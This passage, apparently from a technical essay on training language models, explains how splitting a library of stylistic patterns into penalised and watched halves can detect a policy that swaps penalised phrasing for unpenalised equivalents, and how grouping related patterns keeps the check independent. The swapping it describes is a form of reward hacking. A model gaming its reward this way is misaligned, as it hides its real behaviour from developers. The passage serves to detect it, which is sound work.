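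| Penalised half | Watched half | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | The policy also gave up habits that training did not penalise |
| 1 | 6 | The penalty removed only its targets |
| 1 | 9 | The policy replaced the penalised habits with watched ones |

The developer should keep closely related patterns in the same half. If "crucial" were penalised and "pivotal" only monitored, the policy might replace "crucial" with "pivotal", or it might drop both and make the improvement look broader than it is. Grouping related patterns before dividing them, much as Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria, would reduce this problem. The developer should also repeat both runs with different random seeds.

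Even then, the watched half covers only known patterns, so the developer would still need to count all words and phrases from time to time, and could add any new patterns found this way to the watched half. If the developer starts to penalise a watched pattern, its count is no longer independent evidence, and the developer needs to replace it with another pattern in the watched half.

The better design depends on what other evidence the developer has. A team that regularly pays skilled readers to compare outputs can penalise every pattern in the library, because the readers' choices remain an independent check. If the pattern count is a team's only check on its reward model, the team should keep at least part of the library out of training.
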